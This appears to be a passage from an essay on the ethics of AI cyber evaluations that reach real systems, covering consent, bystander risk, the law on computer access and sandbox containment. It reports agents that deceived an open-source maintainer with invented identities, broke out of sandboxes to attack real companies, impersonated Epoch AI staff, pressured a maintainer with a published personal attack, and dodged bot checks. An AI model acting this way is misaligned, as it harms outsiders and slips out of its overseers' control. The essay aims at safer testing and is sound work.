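Fernandez Lynch took a more useful test from the law of negligence, which asks whether someone who imposed a risk behaved reasonably. A reasonable person considers the value of the activity, whether a less risky alternative exists, and whether the people at risk could avoid the harm. The question about alternatives matters most here. AISI opened the connection so that its agents could download tools, but an evaluator can often download those tools in advance. If the evaluator could run most of the test offline, the risk to outsiders should be weighed against only the benefit the connection adds, not the value of the whole evaluation.

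Medical studies that deliberately infect volunteers are a close parallel. Some ethicists want researchers to ask permission from people whom the volunteers might infect. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how strict biosafety, with volunteers isolated until they are no longer contagious, can make this unnecessary by cutting the risk to others to near zero. That isolation restricts the volunteers' freedom of movement. Isolation is easier to demand in a cyber evaluation because the burden falls on the evaluator, who must do the engineering work and accept some loss of realism.

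### Can benefits to society justify the rest?

Isolation is never perfect, so some risk will remain, and existing rules are little help in deciding whether it is acceptable. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US regulations set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a review of guidelines and scholarship, found some sources that barely consider bystanders and others that protect them more strongly than participants.

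It is hard to deny that researchers owe something to people outside the test. According to SACHRP, the US government began making reparations in 1975 to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects in the Tuskegee study but had probably caught syphilis because of it.

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman came to the question of risk to bystanders through gene therapy, in which patients can shed engineered viruses that reach the people around them. He defined bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people, other than research subjects, as a direct consequence of research activities. This definition covers a software maintainer whom an agent deceives during a test. It excludes harm from the knowledge that research produces, such as harm to the victim of a criminal who learned a technique from the published results.

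David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, defended the word "identifiable" at the OHRP workshop because he thought that reviewers who consider people they cannot identify are starting to make public policy. Shah disagreed because a participant may infect people the researchers don't know. Her view fits cyber evaluations better. Nobody at AISI could have named the maintainer before the run, but they could easily have worked out that open-source projects have maintainers.

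Resnik and his colleague Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that the general duty to avoid harm requires review boards to consider third parties whom research directly affects. In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that boards were the wrong bodies for the job, but that outsiders presumably need stricter safeguards of other kinds because consent cannot protect them. Research subjects usually accept a risk that somebody has explained, and may get something in return, whereas outsiders face an unknown risk without compensation or any way to escape it.

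One argument against this is that the research would also help people. The Menlo working group itself wanted researchers to weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher who spoke at the OHRP workshop, said that cancelling a dangerous study may only move the risk to patients who go without the knowledge. Cancelling a cyber evaluation could likewise spare a maintainer one risk but expose them to an untested model.

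This is consequentialist reasoning, which judges an action by its results. Deontological ethics starts instead from duties and rights. On that view, no amount of benefit to strangers can outweigh the maintainer's right not to be deceived. Research ethics has mostly leaned toward this view. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* explains that people commonly present the field as anti-utilitarian, because it protects individual participants even when harming a few would help many others.

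*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents dilemmas in which weighing consequences and respecting rights lead to different answers. In one, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can fix the flaw, and nobody will ever exploit it. If the researchers publish it, frightened patients may have the implant removed, even though it adds ten years to their lives. Someone who weighs consequences would keep quiet, while someone who starts from the patients' right to make an informed choice would tell them. Kohno and Acar, who work in computer security, had seen conference committees get stuck on disputed papers. They think this can happen because members use different ethical frameworks without realising it.

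The dilemmas work because they allow only two options and remove almost all uncertainty, as Kohno and colleagues stress. In a cyber evaluation, the risks are usually uncertain and researchers have a third option, running the test without the connection. The philosophical dispute therefore matters less in practice than it first seems to. If an isolated test would reveal nearly as much, a consequentialist should reject the open one because the extra risk yields so little information, and a defender of rights should reject it too. They disagree when only a real connection would answer the question, for example when a developer wants to know how well an agent attacks defended systems that no laboratory can copy.

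A rights-based view must also allow some risk to people who have not consented. Otherwise it would forbid driving, which Resnik gave as an example of a risk that society accepts for its benefits. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, offers one possible distinction, between research subjects and bystanders. Researchers use subjects as a means to knowledge, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risk. They do not use bystanders in this way, so Walen thinks that putting bystanders at risk is morally different.

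That might excuse an evaluator whose agent accidentally slowed down a stranger's server. It is a weaker excuse for AISI, because the agent's plan depended on the maintainer's approval, and the agent lied to get it. AISI could answer that only the agent used the maintainer, and that no human intended it. But that answer gets weaker with each such incident, because an evaluator who knows that agents use people this way and still opens the connection has accepted that it may happen.

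The benefit to society also has to be real. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel whether to fund a study that would infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. The panel thought that consent and precautions could justify the risk to the volunteers. But nobody knew how long the volunteers could pass on the virus, which might reach sexual partners and fetuses. The panel also learned that the vaccine's sponsors did not plan to wait for the results, so the study would do less to speed up a vaccine than intended. The panel advised against going ahead. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) points out that existing rules handle such cases poorly.

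AISI's evaluation does not do well by the panel's standard. Comparing two cyber ranges helps prepare for later tests, but that is a small benefit to weigh against the risk to people outside the test.

Hausman thought a political problem underlay the ethical one, because people whom research puts at risk should have some say in how society regulates it. He doubted that experts could give them that say by weighing risks on their behalf. AISI is a government body, so it answers to British voters, unlike a company's evaluators, but most open-source maintainers can't vote in Britain.

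### The Carna botnet

In 2012 an anonymous researcher ran something like this experiment by hand, mapping the internet through other people's devices with much more care than most intruders take. The researcher's account, *Internet Census 2012*, traces the idea to a joke about trying "root" as both username and password on random addresses. That login worked on a huge number of home routers and television boxes. The researcher logged in, uploaded a small program and used each device to scan for more. The network, called the Carna botnet, ran on about 420,000 devices and probed every address in IPv4, the internet's older and still dominant addressing system.

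The researcher took many precautions. The program ran at the lowest priority, shut itself down if something went wrong and disappeared when the device restarted. A text file on each device explained the project and gave an email address. The researcher ignored the traffic passing through the devices and excluded rare types of machine, because some of these controlled industrial equipment or door locks. When a malicious botnet called Aidra started spreading through the same devices, Carna temporarily blocked the access route that both were using. The researcher accepted that this could cause some collateral damage, but expected Aidra to cause more.

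The results were useful. The census found 420 million addresses that replied more than once to a simple signal, and about 1.2 million unprotected devices. The researcher put all the data in the public domain but kept the botnet's code secret, because others could have abused it.

The researcher wrote, "No devices were harmed during this experiment," but could not really have known this. If a router failed, its owner would have had to find a text file inside it to learn whom to tell. SecurityWeek quoted the researcher's claim alongside an objection from Mark Schloesser, of the security company Rapid7, that collecting data this way was "highly illegal in most countries".

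Even on a consequentialist view, the case for Carna is weaker than its results suggest. Academic researchers had already made a census of the internet in 2006 without hijacking anyone's devices, and the anonymous researcher copied the design of their maps. The botnet's benefit was therefore only its extra speed and detail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Carna botnet* quotes the researcher as saying that the motive was largely to have fun on a scale that few people ever would. Under the Menlo Report, only benefits to society are weighed against the risk to individuals, so the researcher's enjoyment doesn't count.

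Even if no device failed and there was no other way to get the data, running code on the machines without permission still seems wrong. The owners were entitled to decide what ran on them, and they did not give up that right by leaving a factory password in place. A rights-based view explains this easily, while a consequentialist has to appeal to side effects, such as the example set for less careful people. This case is the best reason to think that an evaluator can wrong an outsider without causing any damage that would be counted in an incident report.

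Carna's author also had the advantage that the program followed the rule against touching industrial controllers on every device whose hardware it identified correctly. Evaluators lack this advantage because an agent given the same rule may stop following it after many hours.

Whether other people may use the results is a separate question. In Kohno and colleagues' second dilemma, researchers could use records stolen from a job-matching company to find out whether its AI system was biased, but many applicants want every copy deleted. Evaluators have a similar problem after a spill, because the transcript contains whatever the agent read, which may include strangers' private messages. Investigators need the transcript to establish what happened, which also benefits the outsiders. Keeping their messages for unrelated research is much harder to defend. The Menlo working group wanted researchers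 to protect such records for as long as they existed and to destroy them after a reasonable period.

### The spill as a discovery

AISI described its agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This view has some merit. AISI noted that deception of this kind by an agent pursuing a goal had been largely theoretical until recently, and that there was now a real case. Anthropic also learned a good deal from replaying its own incidents.

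Simulations may not replace such evidence. A sceptic can dismiss harm in a simulated exercise as play-acting, especially when the model recognised the simulation, as Anthropic's newer models did. Messages that reached a real maintainer are harder to dismiss, although AISI has not established what its agent believed at the time.

None of this can justify the risk afterwards, because whether a risk was acceptable depends on what the evaluator knew when taking it. A driver who runs a red light and discovers that the brakes are failing has learned something important, but the discovery doesn't justify running the light. A consequentialist can agree, because the sensible version of that view judges decisions by their expected results. If actual results were the standard, AISI's decision to open the connection would have been right or wrong depending on how alert one maintainer happened to be.

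AISI also said that it had surfaced the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation". That overstates the control, because AISI had not designed the runs to study deception and had no monitoring built to catch it. An evaluator studying whether agents deceive maintainers could recruit people to play maintainers on a private copy of a code-hosting site. This would be less realistic, but the evaluator would be watching from the start and could stop the run. To its credit, AISI did not use the discovery as an excuse, and called the episode a serious incident.

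Treating spills as findings would also change evaluators' incentives. Kohno and colleagues describe a similar debate about papers based on unethical experiments. Some reviewers want to publish them with a warning so that nobody repeats the experiment, while others fear that publication rewards the people who ran it. Evaluators should probably publish everything about a spill and still record it as a failure. Others may repeat a spill that an evaluator hides, and evaluators that gain prestige from spills have less reason to prevent them.

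Claiming the knowledge as a benefit raises a further difficulty. Walen's argument for treating bystanders differently depends on researchers not using them as a means. Once an evaluator counts the maintainer's reactions as data about how models deceive people, the maintainer starts to look like a research subject whose consent nobody sought. SACHRP similarly said that collecting information about an outsider only to assess their exposure to harm is generally not research on them, but can become so as part of a systematic study. An evaluator can and should therefore investigate what happened to the maintainer, but it cannot cite the encounter as a reason the test was worth running and still treat the maintainer as a mere bystander.

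### Who bears the risk and who gains

Even a risk that is small overall can be distributed unfairly. Under the Menlo principle of justice, the people most likely to benefit from research should bear its burdens. This assumes that researchers choose who bears them. When a test spills onto real systems, the agent chooses instead, and it is likely to target poorly defended systems because they are easier to break into. The burden can then fall on the least protected people without anyone intending it.

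The 2026 cases only partly fit this pattern. Hugging Face was neither small nor defenceless, but the company that happened to share a fictional firm's name lacked common security practices, and its users lost their privacy without having made any decision about its security. Herington said at the OHRP workshop that outsiders differ in how well they can protect themselves, and that a test of reasonable risk should take this into account. An evaluator that estimates the harm to an average company will underestimate the harm to a small one, which may have no security staff or recent backup.

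Open-source maintainers are in a different position because many are volunteers. A company that would not ask them for a week of unpaid work can impose it on them by accident. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in effect an unpaid part of AISI's safety system, without knowing it. AISI then advised organisations to be careful about outside code and contributions. This is sensible advice against criminals, but it also makes the people at risk responsible for protecting themselves from the next evaluation.

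Developers learn from these tests whether they can sell a model and what safeguards it needs, and governments get early warning of new dangers. Small firms and volunteers also benefit if developers act on the results, but often later and less directly. It is reasonable to restrict the strongest cyber abilities to small groups, as Anthropic does and OpenAI planned to do at first, but a volunteer who runs a widely used project without a security budget is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

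Evaluators could partly even this out by offering maintainers free help with finding and fixing flaws, or by paying for security reviews of the small projects their test environments depend on. James Lavery, who works on ethics in global health, argued at the OHRP workshop that research should create value for everyone with a stake in it, and such help would do that. It would not replace permission, however, because a maintainer who accepts a free security review has not agreed to let an agent lie to them.

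## Consent and authorisation

A maintainer who wants to help with AI testing can consent, as a person, to take part in a study, and can authorise an agent to work on computers or code they control. Like everyone else on a code-hosting site, they have also accepted its terms of use. Each of these agreements covers something different, and often a different person has to give it, so none of them amounts to general permission.

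### Why one permission does not supply another

Informed consent protects people's right to decide what happens to them. *The Menlo Report* requires researchers to describe the project and its risks accurately, in language that a 14-year-old could follow. People must be free to refuse, or to withdraw later, without suffering for it. Consent covers only the research purpose described, and one member of an organisation cannot consent for the others.

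Only someone entitled to control access to a system can authorise an attack on it. When a company hires penetration testers, who break into its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, the contract normally lists the machines they may attack. An employee who agrees to join a study cannot authorise an attack on the company's servers. The company's signature doesn't show that the employee has agreed to let an agent deceive them, and it is even weaker evidence of consent from the customers whose messages are stored on those servers.

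The Menlo working group allowed a network provider to act as a proxy and consent on its customers' behalf when researchers have no practical way of reaching them. The group saw this as a compromise for low-risk work and worried that providers differ in how well they understand requests for consent.

Terms of use are a contract between a platform and its users. GitHub lets anyone with an account propose a change to a public project, so a maintainer has to expect proposals from strangers, including bad ones. That doesn't mean the maintainer has volunteered for an experiment. The Menlo group wanted researchers to treat the terms users had accepted as only one factor in deciding how to seek consent, whether those terms favoured the research or restricted it.

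An agent can violate a website's terms of use without gaining unauthorised access. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found traces of agents collecting data from sites run by the White House, federal departments and five US states. The agents often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes violated explicit usage policies, but the researchers found no case in which they obtained anything that wasn't already public. Agents also tried a basic SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary request, on a US Department of Education site, and made a similarly crude attempt on Library and Archives Canada. Both attempts failed. Evaluators should record policy violations separately from SQL injection attempts when they find them in a transcript, because a policy violation misuses access that the site offers to everyone,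 while an SQL injection seeks access that the site doesn't offer.

Some of the requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages for its users. The archive can permit use of its own service, but it cannot authorise anyone to attack another party's site through it.

Ordinary benchmarks can lead to the same conduct. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection from a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, includes benchmark runs in which several models, Grok 4.5 among them, tried to get around registration and bot checks at the EPA, the US environmental regulator. The investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Still, a bot check is a fairly clear sign that automated visitors are unwelcome, even when the information behind it is harmless.

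### When researchers may go ahead without consent

Someone who models traffic on a major internet link cannot ask the millions of people whose messages cross it. For such cases, the Menlo Report relies on four conditions in the Common Rule, all of which a review board must find satisfied before it waives consent:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
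3. Researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
4. Whenever appropriate, researchers will give the subjects further relevant information afterwards.

An evaluator would struggle to persuade a board to waive consent for a cyber evaluation with open internet access and no filters. The third condition for a waiver is that the research would be impracticable without it. Much of the research could run offline with volunteers, although the evaluator could plausibly say that it can't ask everyone an online agent might contact, because the agent hasn't yet chosen them. The first condition is even harder to meet, because a board could hardly call the risk minimal after the spills of 2026.

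An ethics board can waive the need for a subject's consent, but it can't authorise access to someone else's computer. The Menlo group warned that researchers with a waiver may still break privacy or trespass laws that require permission from the computer's owner or the people communicating.

Deception needs a further safeguard, whether researchers mislead people in the consent form or obtain a waiver and tell them nothing. A board may require a debriefing, in which the researchers explain afterwards what they did, partly to repair the subjects' trust. When a board has waived consent, it often also requires researchers to notify people afterwards and let them have their data destroyed.

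The Menlo group recognised that in a study of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords), someone might suffer more from learning that researchers had fooled them than from the trick itself. A researcher can therefore ask the board to waive the debriefing too. This argument deserves some suspicion, since the waiver also spares the researcher an unpleasant conversation. It is particularly weak for a maintainer, who needs to know which of an agent's accounts were false.

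If an evaluation spills over to real people, the evaluator should debrief them. But debriefing is meant for studies in which an ethics board has already approved the deception as limited and necessary. Telling people afterwards that an agent lied to them can repair some of the damage, but it does not replace that approval.

### Notice and opt-out

Researchers who scan the whole internet face an extreme consent problem because they probe nearly every connected network. In *ZMap* (2013), Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman presented a tool that could probe every IPv4 address from a single machine in under 45 minutes. They could not ask the owners for consent first, so they made the scans easy to identify and easy to opt out of.

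Anyone who looked up the scanning machine's address found a name that identified it as part of a research project, and a web page there explained the project's purpose and gave a contact. Owners who objected could have their networks excluded from later scans, and after about 200 scans these exclusions covered roughly 0.1% of the public address space. The researchers also recommended spreading the traffic out and scanning no more often than the research required.

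That small share doesn't prove that everyone else agreed. Most owners never noticed the scans, and silence from someone who knows nothing about a study isn't consent. The practice is defensible mainly because each scan does so little. It checks whether a machine accepts a certain kind of connection, and machines on the internet receive such checks constantly. The Carna botnet's creator also gave notice, but notice could not make up for running a program on people's devices without permission.

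Evaluators could borrow parts of this system. They could send a test's traffic from fixed, labelled addresses and publish a telephone number that is staffed during the test, so that an administrator who saw strange activity would know whom to call. But the labels would fail if the agent could route its traffic through Tor, as happened in AISI's test. An opt-out list also cannot protect a company that has never heard of the evaluator. If an agent may attack the systems it finds, limiting it to those whose owners have agreed is safer than relying on owners to opt out.

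### The hypocrite commits study

Security researchers tested open-source maintainers without their consent before AI agents did. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether someone could sneak vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to the kernel's maintainers, who review them.

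Wu and Lu noticed that the kernel contains many incomplete vulnerabilities, which meet all but one of the conditions for an exploitable flaw. A patch can fix a real but small problem while quietly supplying the missing condition. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

The researchers sent kernel maintainers three flawed patches under false names. Each patch changed fewer than five lines, to limit the time maintainers spent on it. When a maintainer indicated that a patch looked good, the researchers were to point out the flaw immediately, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and offer a correct one. They reported that none of the flawed code entered the kernel.

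The researchers didn't seek ethics approval beforehand because they believed they were studying the patching process, not the people in it. When Lu publicised the work in November 2020, critics objected that the maintainers were people and had not consented. The researchers then went to the university's IRB, which determined that the study was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*.

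The IRB's decision makes some sense under the Common Rule, which covers data *about* a living individual, because the researchers were studying a review process and collected no personal information. But they studied it by deceiving particular people and watching how they reacted. Under Menlo's test of potential harm, the study would have gone to full review however the researchers described what they were studying.

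The dispute became much bigger in April 2021, when a doctoral student in Lu's group submitted patches of little value to the kernel, which he said came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, took them for another experiment, banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers said that the new patches had nothing to do with the hypocrite commits, but by then few maintainers were inclined to believe them. Debriefing is meant to prevent this loss of trust.

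The university's computer science department suspended the line of research. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, demanded the paper's withdrawal and a full account of the flawed patches. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the conference took place. They wrote that they should have worked with the kernel community first, and that they didn't want the paper to serve as a model for others.

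The foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May that developers had caught or ignored all the incorrect patches in the experiment. Volunteers had also rechecked 435 of the university's past contributions. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair, and most of the rest had already been fixed or were no longer relevant. The board found no sign that the faults were deliberate. Three patches of a few lines each had helped prompt a review of hundreds, and an assessment based on the patches' length would not have predicted that work.

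The study had some value, because Linux is critical infrastructure, its reviewers are overworked, and criminals won't ask permission before they send bad code. The researchers also couldn't warn reviewers about a flawed patch without making them read it more carefully. But they could have asked the project's leaders for approval and invited reviewers to agree to an unannounced test at some point in the following year. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing messages face much the same problem, and someone in charge there knows about the test and can stop it.

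### When an agent does the same

AISI's agent also used false identities to offer a maintainer code with a hidden purpose. The Minnesota researchers are more blameworthy than AISI for the deception itself, because they deceived maintainers deliberately, whereas nobody at AISI had told the agent to approach one.

For the maintainer, though, the agent's approach was worse. The Minnesota procedure ended with the researchers revealing the flaw, but the agent was trying to get its code accepted and had no set point at which to stop and explain. If the university study was unacceptable without consent even with a built-in stop, an evaluator can't defend running a test without consent when the foreseeable results include the same deception and there is no such stop.

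A maintainer who refuses an agent's request may still be harmed. Anthropic (2026) recounts an incident outside any evaluation, in which an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Informed consent requires that people can say no without suffering for it. An evaluator who lets an agent contact strangers cannot promise them this without controlling what the agent can do after they refuse.

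The Linux community was able to respond by banning a university, which worked because most of the university's contributors used university email addresses. If an agent invents identities, the project has nobody to ban, and its maintainers may respond by making it harder for all unknown people to contribute. Evaluators who rely on open-source software have their own reasons to avoid that.

### The tests on Epoch AI's website

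The October 2026 case at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, involved both a system and people's identities. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published by Epoch AI, describes three events involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation, during an outside alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch's website, attempted exploits and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

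It is good that there was no data breach, but that doesn't settle the question of consent. Epoch publishes much of its research on its public website for anyone to read and use, but this doesn't give visitors permission to test the site for weaknesses. Only Epoch could authorise such a test, and even a failed exploit is an attempt to go beyond what the owner allows.

Impersonation is a separate wrong because it uses a person's name and standing as well as an organisation's systems. Epoch could have agreed to a test of its website without agreeing to the impersonation of its employees. Even if its managers had approved the impersonation, those employees and anyone who might have received a message in their name would have had reason to expect a say.

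Evaluators could easily omit precautions from an alignment evaluation that they would take in a cyber evaluation, because the alignment evaluation may have nothing to do with hacking. But the website's owner faces the same risk under either label. Precautions should depend on what an agent can do and reach, whatever the test is supposed to measure.

An evaluator that wants agents to work on a live site can ask the owner first. They can then agree which pages are in scope, choose a quiet time and decide who may end the test. Someone has to watch the test while it runs, because the owner's permission doesn't keep an agent within the agreed limits. Afterwards, the owner also needs a complete account, including the failed attempts, because evaluators are most likely to leave those out and they show what the agent was looking for.

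These steps may make the test somewhat less realistic, because a warned owner might strengthen the site or react differently to an alert. The evaluator can tell a few people at the target about the test without telling its defenders. Penetration testers commonly work this way, and it suits an evaluator who wants to see whether a real security team would notice an agent.

### Testing a live network with permission

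*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) showed that evaluators can get realistic results this way. The researchers had ten human professionals and several AI agents run penetration tests on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. In the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, a supervisor model hands tasks to other models and checks what they find.

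The university had a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how they may look for weaknesses and report them. The policy offered safe harbour (protection for people who keep to the rules) and banned excessively disruptive or destructive actions. The researchers limited the test to 12 subnets (sections of the network). Seven were open to the internet and five required a private connection. Each tester got an account with the permissions of an ordinary student.

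The human testers consented separately, agreeing to let the researchers record their screens and accepting the study's IRB provisions. Each received $2,000. The study needed both this consent and the university's policy allowing access to its network, because neither could substitute for the other.

A member of the research team watched the agents' actions the whole time they worked and could end a session. Someone from the university's IT department watched the network's logs for signs of trouble. No agent went out of scope. The researchers also worked with IT staff to assess and repair the weaknesses that the testers found, so the people who bore the risk also benefited.

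The best version of ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and beat nine of the ten professionals. About 18% of its reports were invalid, as were 45% of a second version's, so owners who authorise such a test are also agreeing to spend time on false alarms. But testing on the university's live network also showed that ARTEMIS did much better there than a simpler system using the same model, a difference that had not appeared on easier capture-the-flag tasks, where the two did about equally well.

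The study is good evidence that researchers can run realistic tests with consent, but weaker evidence that agents will stay within their scope. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in each of two configurations, and most of the other agents stopped early, some within 20 minutes. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also much less capable than those behind the spills of 2026.

Supervision like this also takes a lot of staff time. One person can follow a few agents for a day, but not the many thousands of runs a large developer carries out. Live networks are better reserved for the few tests that need them. Other tests will have to rely more on automated monitoring. AISI made real-time monitoring one of its conditions for resuming its riskiest evaluations.

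The university could authorise testing on its network more easily than it could consent for everyone who used it. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that scans can slow down services and that a successful exploit can expose or destroy data. The students and staff whose files were on those 8,000 machines had not individually agreed to that risk. The Menlo group's idea of a proxy seems reasonable here, because the university had duties to its users, watched the test and could stop it. A hosting company that only rented someone a server would be a poorer proxy.

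An evaluator cannot use a model's willingness to proceed as a check on whether anyone gave permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another existing system refused the university task even though the owner had authorised it. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, which Lin and colleagues attribute to how they built and prompted it. In 2026, other agents attacked companies that had given no authorisation.

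### Authorisation in US and UK law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. For years, prosecutors and judges disagreed about whether using authorised access for a forbidden purpose counted as exceeding it.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. It compared the question to whether a gate is up or down, but left open whether a contract or written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

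Lower courts have meanwhile distinguished unauthorised access from breaches of terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that academics would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking hiring websites' terms to test for discrimination with fictitious profiles. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not accessed LinkedIn without authorisation when it copied public profiles, but later that year a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Conduct can therefore breach a contract without violating the Act. An agent that opens a false account might do this, but one that uses stolen credentials to enter a database would violate the Act.

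British law puts more weight on the owner's consent. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor consent from someone who has that right.

In the *Allison* case (1999), an American Express employee who was authorised to view certain customers' accounts had looked up others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data did not cover other data of the same kind. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's permission to attack one simulated server does not cover a real server nearby, even if the two have the same name.

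A good motive gives researchers less legal protection than they might expect. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning research to test or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. This guidance is for prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also fits cyber evaluations poorly, because an evaluator is usually testing the model rather than trying to fix the outside system it reaches. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act, as Parliament passed it, has no defence for good-faith research, and British security researchers have long campaigned for one.

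### When an agent exceeds its scope unasked

Both statutes were written for people who act knowingly. In a spill, the evaluator meant the agent to attack an imitation, but it attacked something real. Irregular stresses that models tried to enter the real company's domain "despite receiving no such instructions", and Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI had confirmed the attacks in its test were "unprompted". If these accounts are right, a prosecutor would struggle to show that any human intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. A court cannot convict the agent itself, because it is not a person.

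The evaluator's instructions could still matter, because under the British Act the intent need not concern any particular computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find therefore comes closer to the offence than someone who gives it a list of addresses. But the prosecution must also prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and Anthropic and Irregular believed that their agents had no internet access. Another offence in the Act covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer's operation, but it also requires them to have known that the act was unauthorised.

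It is harder to say whose knowledge counts. Opus 4.7 wrote that the users it had found were real, but nobody at Anthropic was reading its output at the time. Courts sometimes treat what an employee knows as known to the company. It is unclear whether they would do the same with text that a model produces, and one reason for caution is that Anthropic itself now doubts that such text shows what Claude believed. But if a model's reasoning never counts as the company's knowledge, an evaluator gains some legal protection by not reading it.

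That protection may have limits, because American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as though they knew it. It remains unsettled whether this would cover an evaluator who expects perhaps one run in a hundred to spill onto someone else's computer, but doesn't know which run or whose computer.

Civil law may give outsiders a better route, because a negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care, not an intention to break in. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of AI systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. The case could clarify how far a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do without being asked. Even if OpenAI wins, that would not mean Hugging Face had given permission, because a court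 can find no one liable for an unauthorised intrusion.

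## The duty to contain a test

Evaluators can't get permission from everyone an agent might reach, so they have to keep the agent away from people who haven't given permission. Malware researchers have faced this problem for two decades. To learn what a malicious program does, they run it on a machine they control and watch. Many of these programs do very little until they receive instructions from their operators over the internet, and then they may send spam or attack strangers from the researchers' network.

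### Block everything first

In *GQ* (2011), Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described a system they had developed and operated over six years for running captured malware. They wanted the malware to behave as it normally would without harming anyone. An analyst using GQ starts by letting no traffic out. The system redirects all outgoing traffic to a server inside the laboratory, which accepts the connections and records them. The analyst uses these records to work out what each kind of traffic is for, then runs the malware again, letting out only traffic that it needs and that looks safe. For example, a program that sends spam can fetch its instructions from the real botnet while its spam goes to a fake mail server.

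An analyst who starts with an open connection and blocks whatever looks harmful has to think of every harm in advance, and a stranger suffers if the analyst misses one. If the analyst starts with everything blocked and forgets to allow something the program needs, the program doesn't work and the analyst loses some time.

In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues reviewed 36 academic papers that relied on running malware and found that 71% described no safety precautions. Some of those researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but readers could not tell. Rossow and colleagues asked researchers both to contain their experiments and to describe how they had done it. AI evaluators could meet the second request with almost no effort by stating in every published result what the agent could connect to.

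Exceptions to network isolation are harder to make safely for an agent than for malware. A malware analyst can run a program repeatedly until its traffic is mostly predictable, then allow one kind of message to one kind of server. An agent may use the same connection differently in every run. AISI allowed a connection so that agents could download tools, and one agent used it to invent colleagues for a software maintainer. OpenAI allowed only an internal service for installing software, and its agents still got out of the sandbox. An evaluator should therefore test every exception as part of the containment. Copying the needed files into the sandbox beforehand is safer still, because then no exception is needed.

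### Closing the connection

In the months after the spills, three organisations set out what containment should involve. Anthropic published practices for its outside evaluators in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. AISI reported on its own changes on 1 October. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, issued *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November.

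Like the malware researchers, Anthropic starts with containment. By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model, which runs on servers elsewhere, and the keys to that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them. If an evaluation needs more access, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they could reliably detect and halt a run in which the model leaves its scope. This is the right question, although Anthropic doesn't define "reliably", and the answer would have been no for every spill of summer 2026.

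AISI has not gone quite as far. Its staff must now justify internet access, and it is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges so that they can keep some realism without an open connection. AISI says it already used such controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents had orders to attack targets.

### Checking the test before it runs

Anthropic wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Checking only when the environment is built would not be enough, because people change networks and forget to tell each other. For the basic check, someone tries from inside the sandbox to reach an outside address that the evaluator owns, and the attempt should fail.

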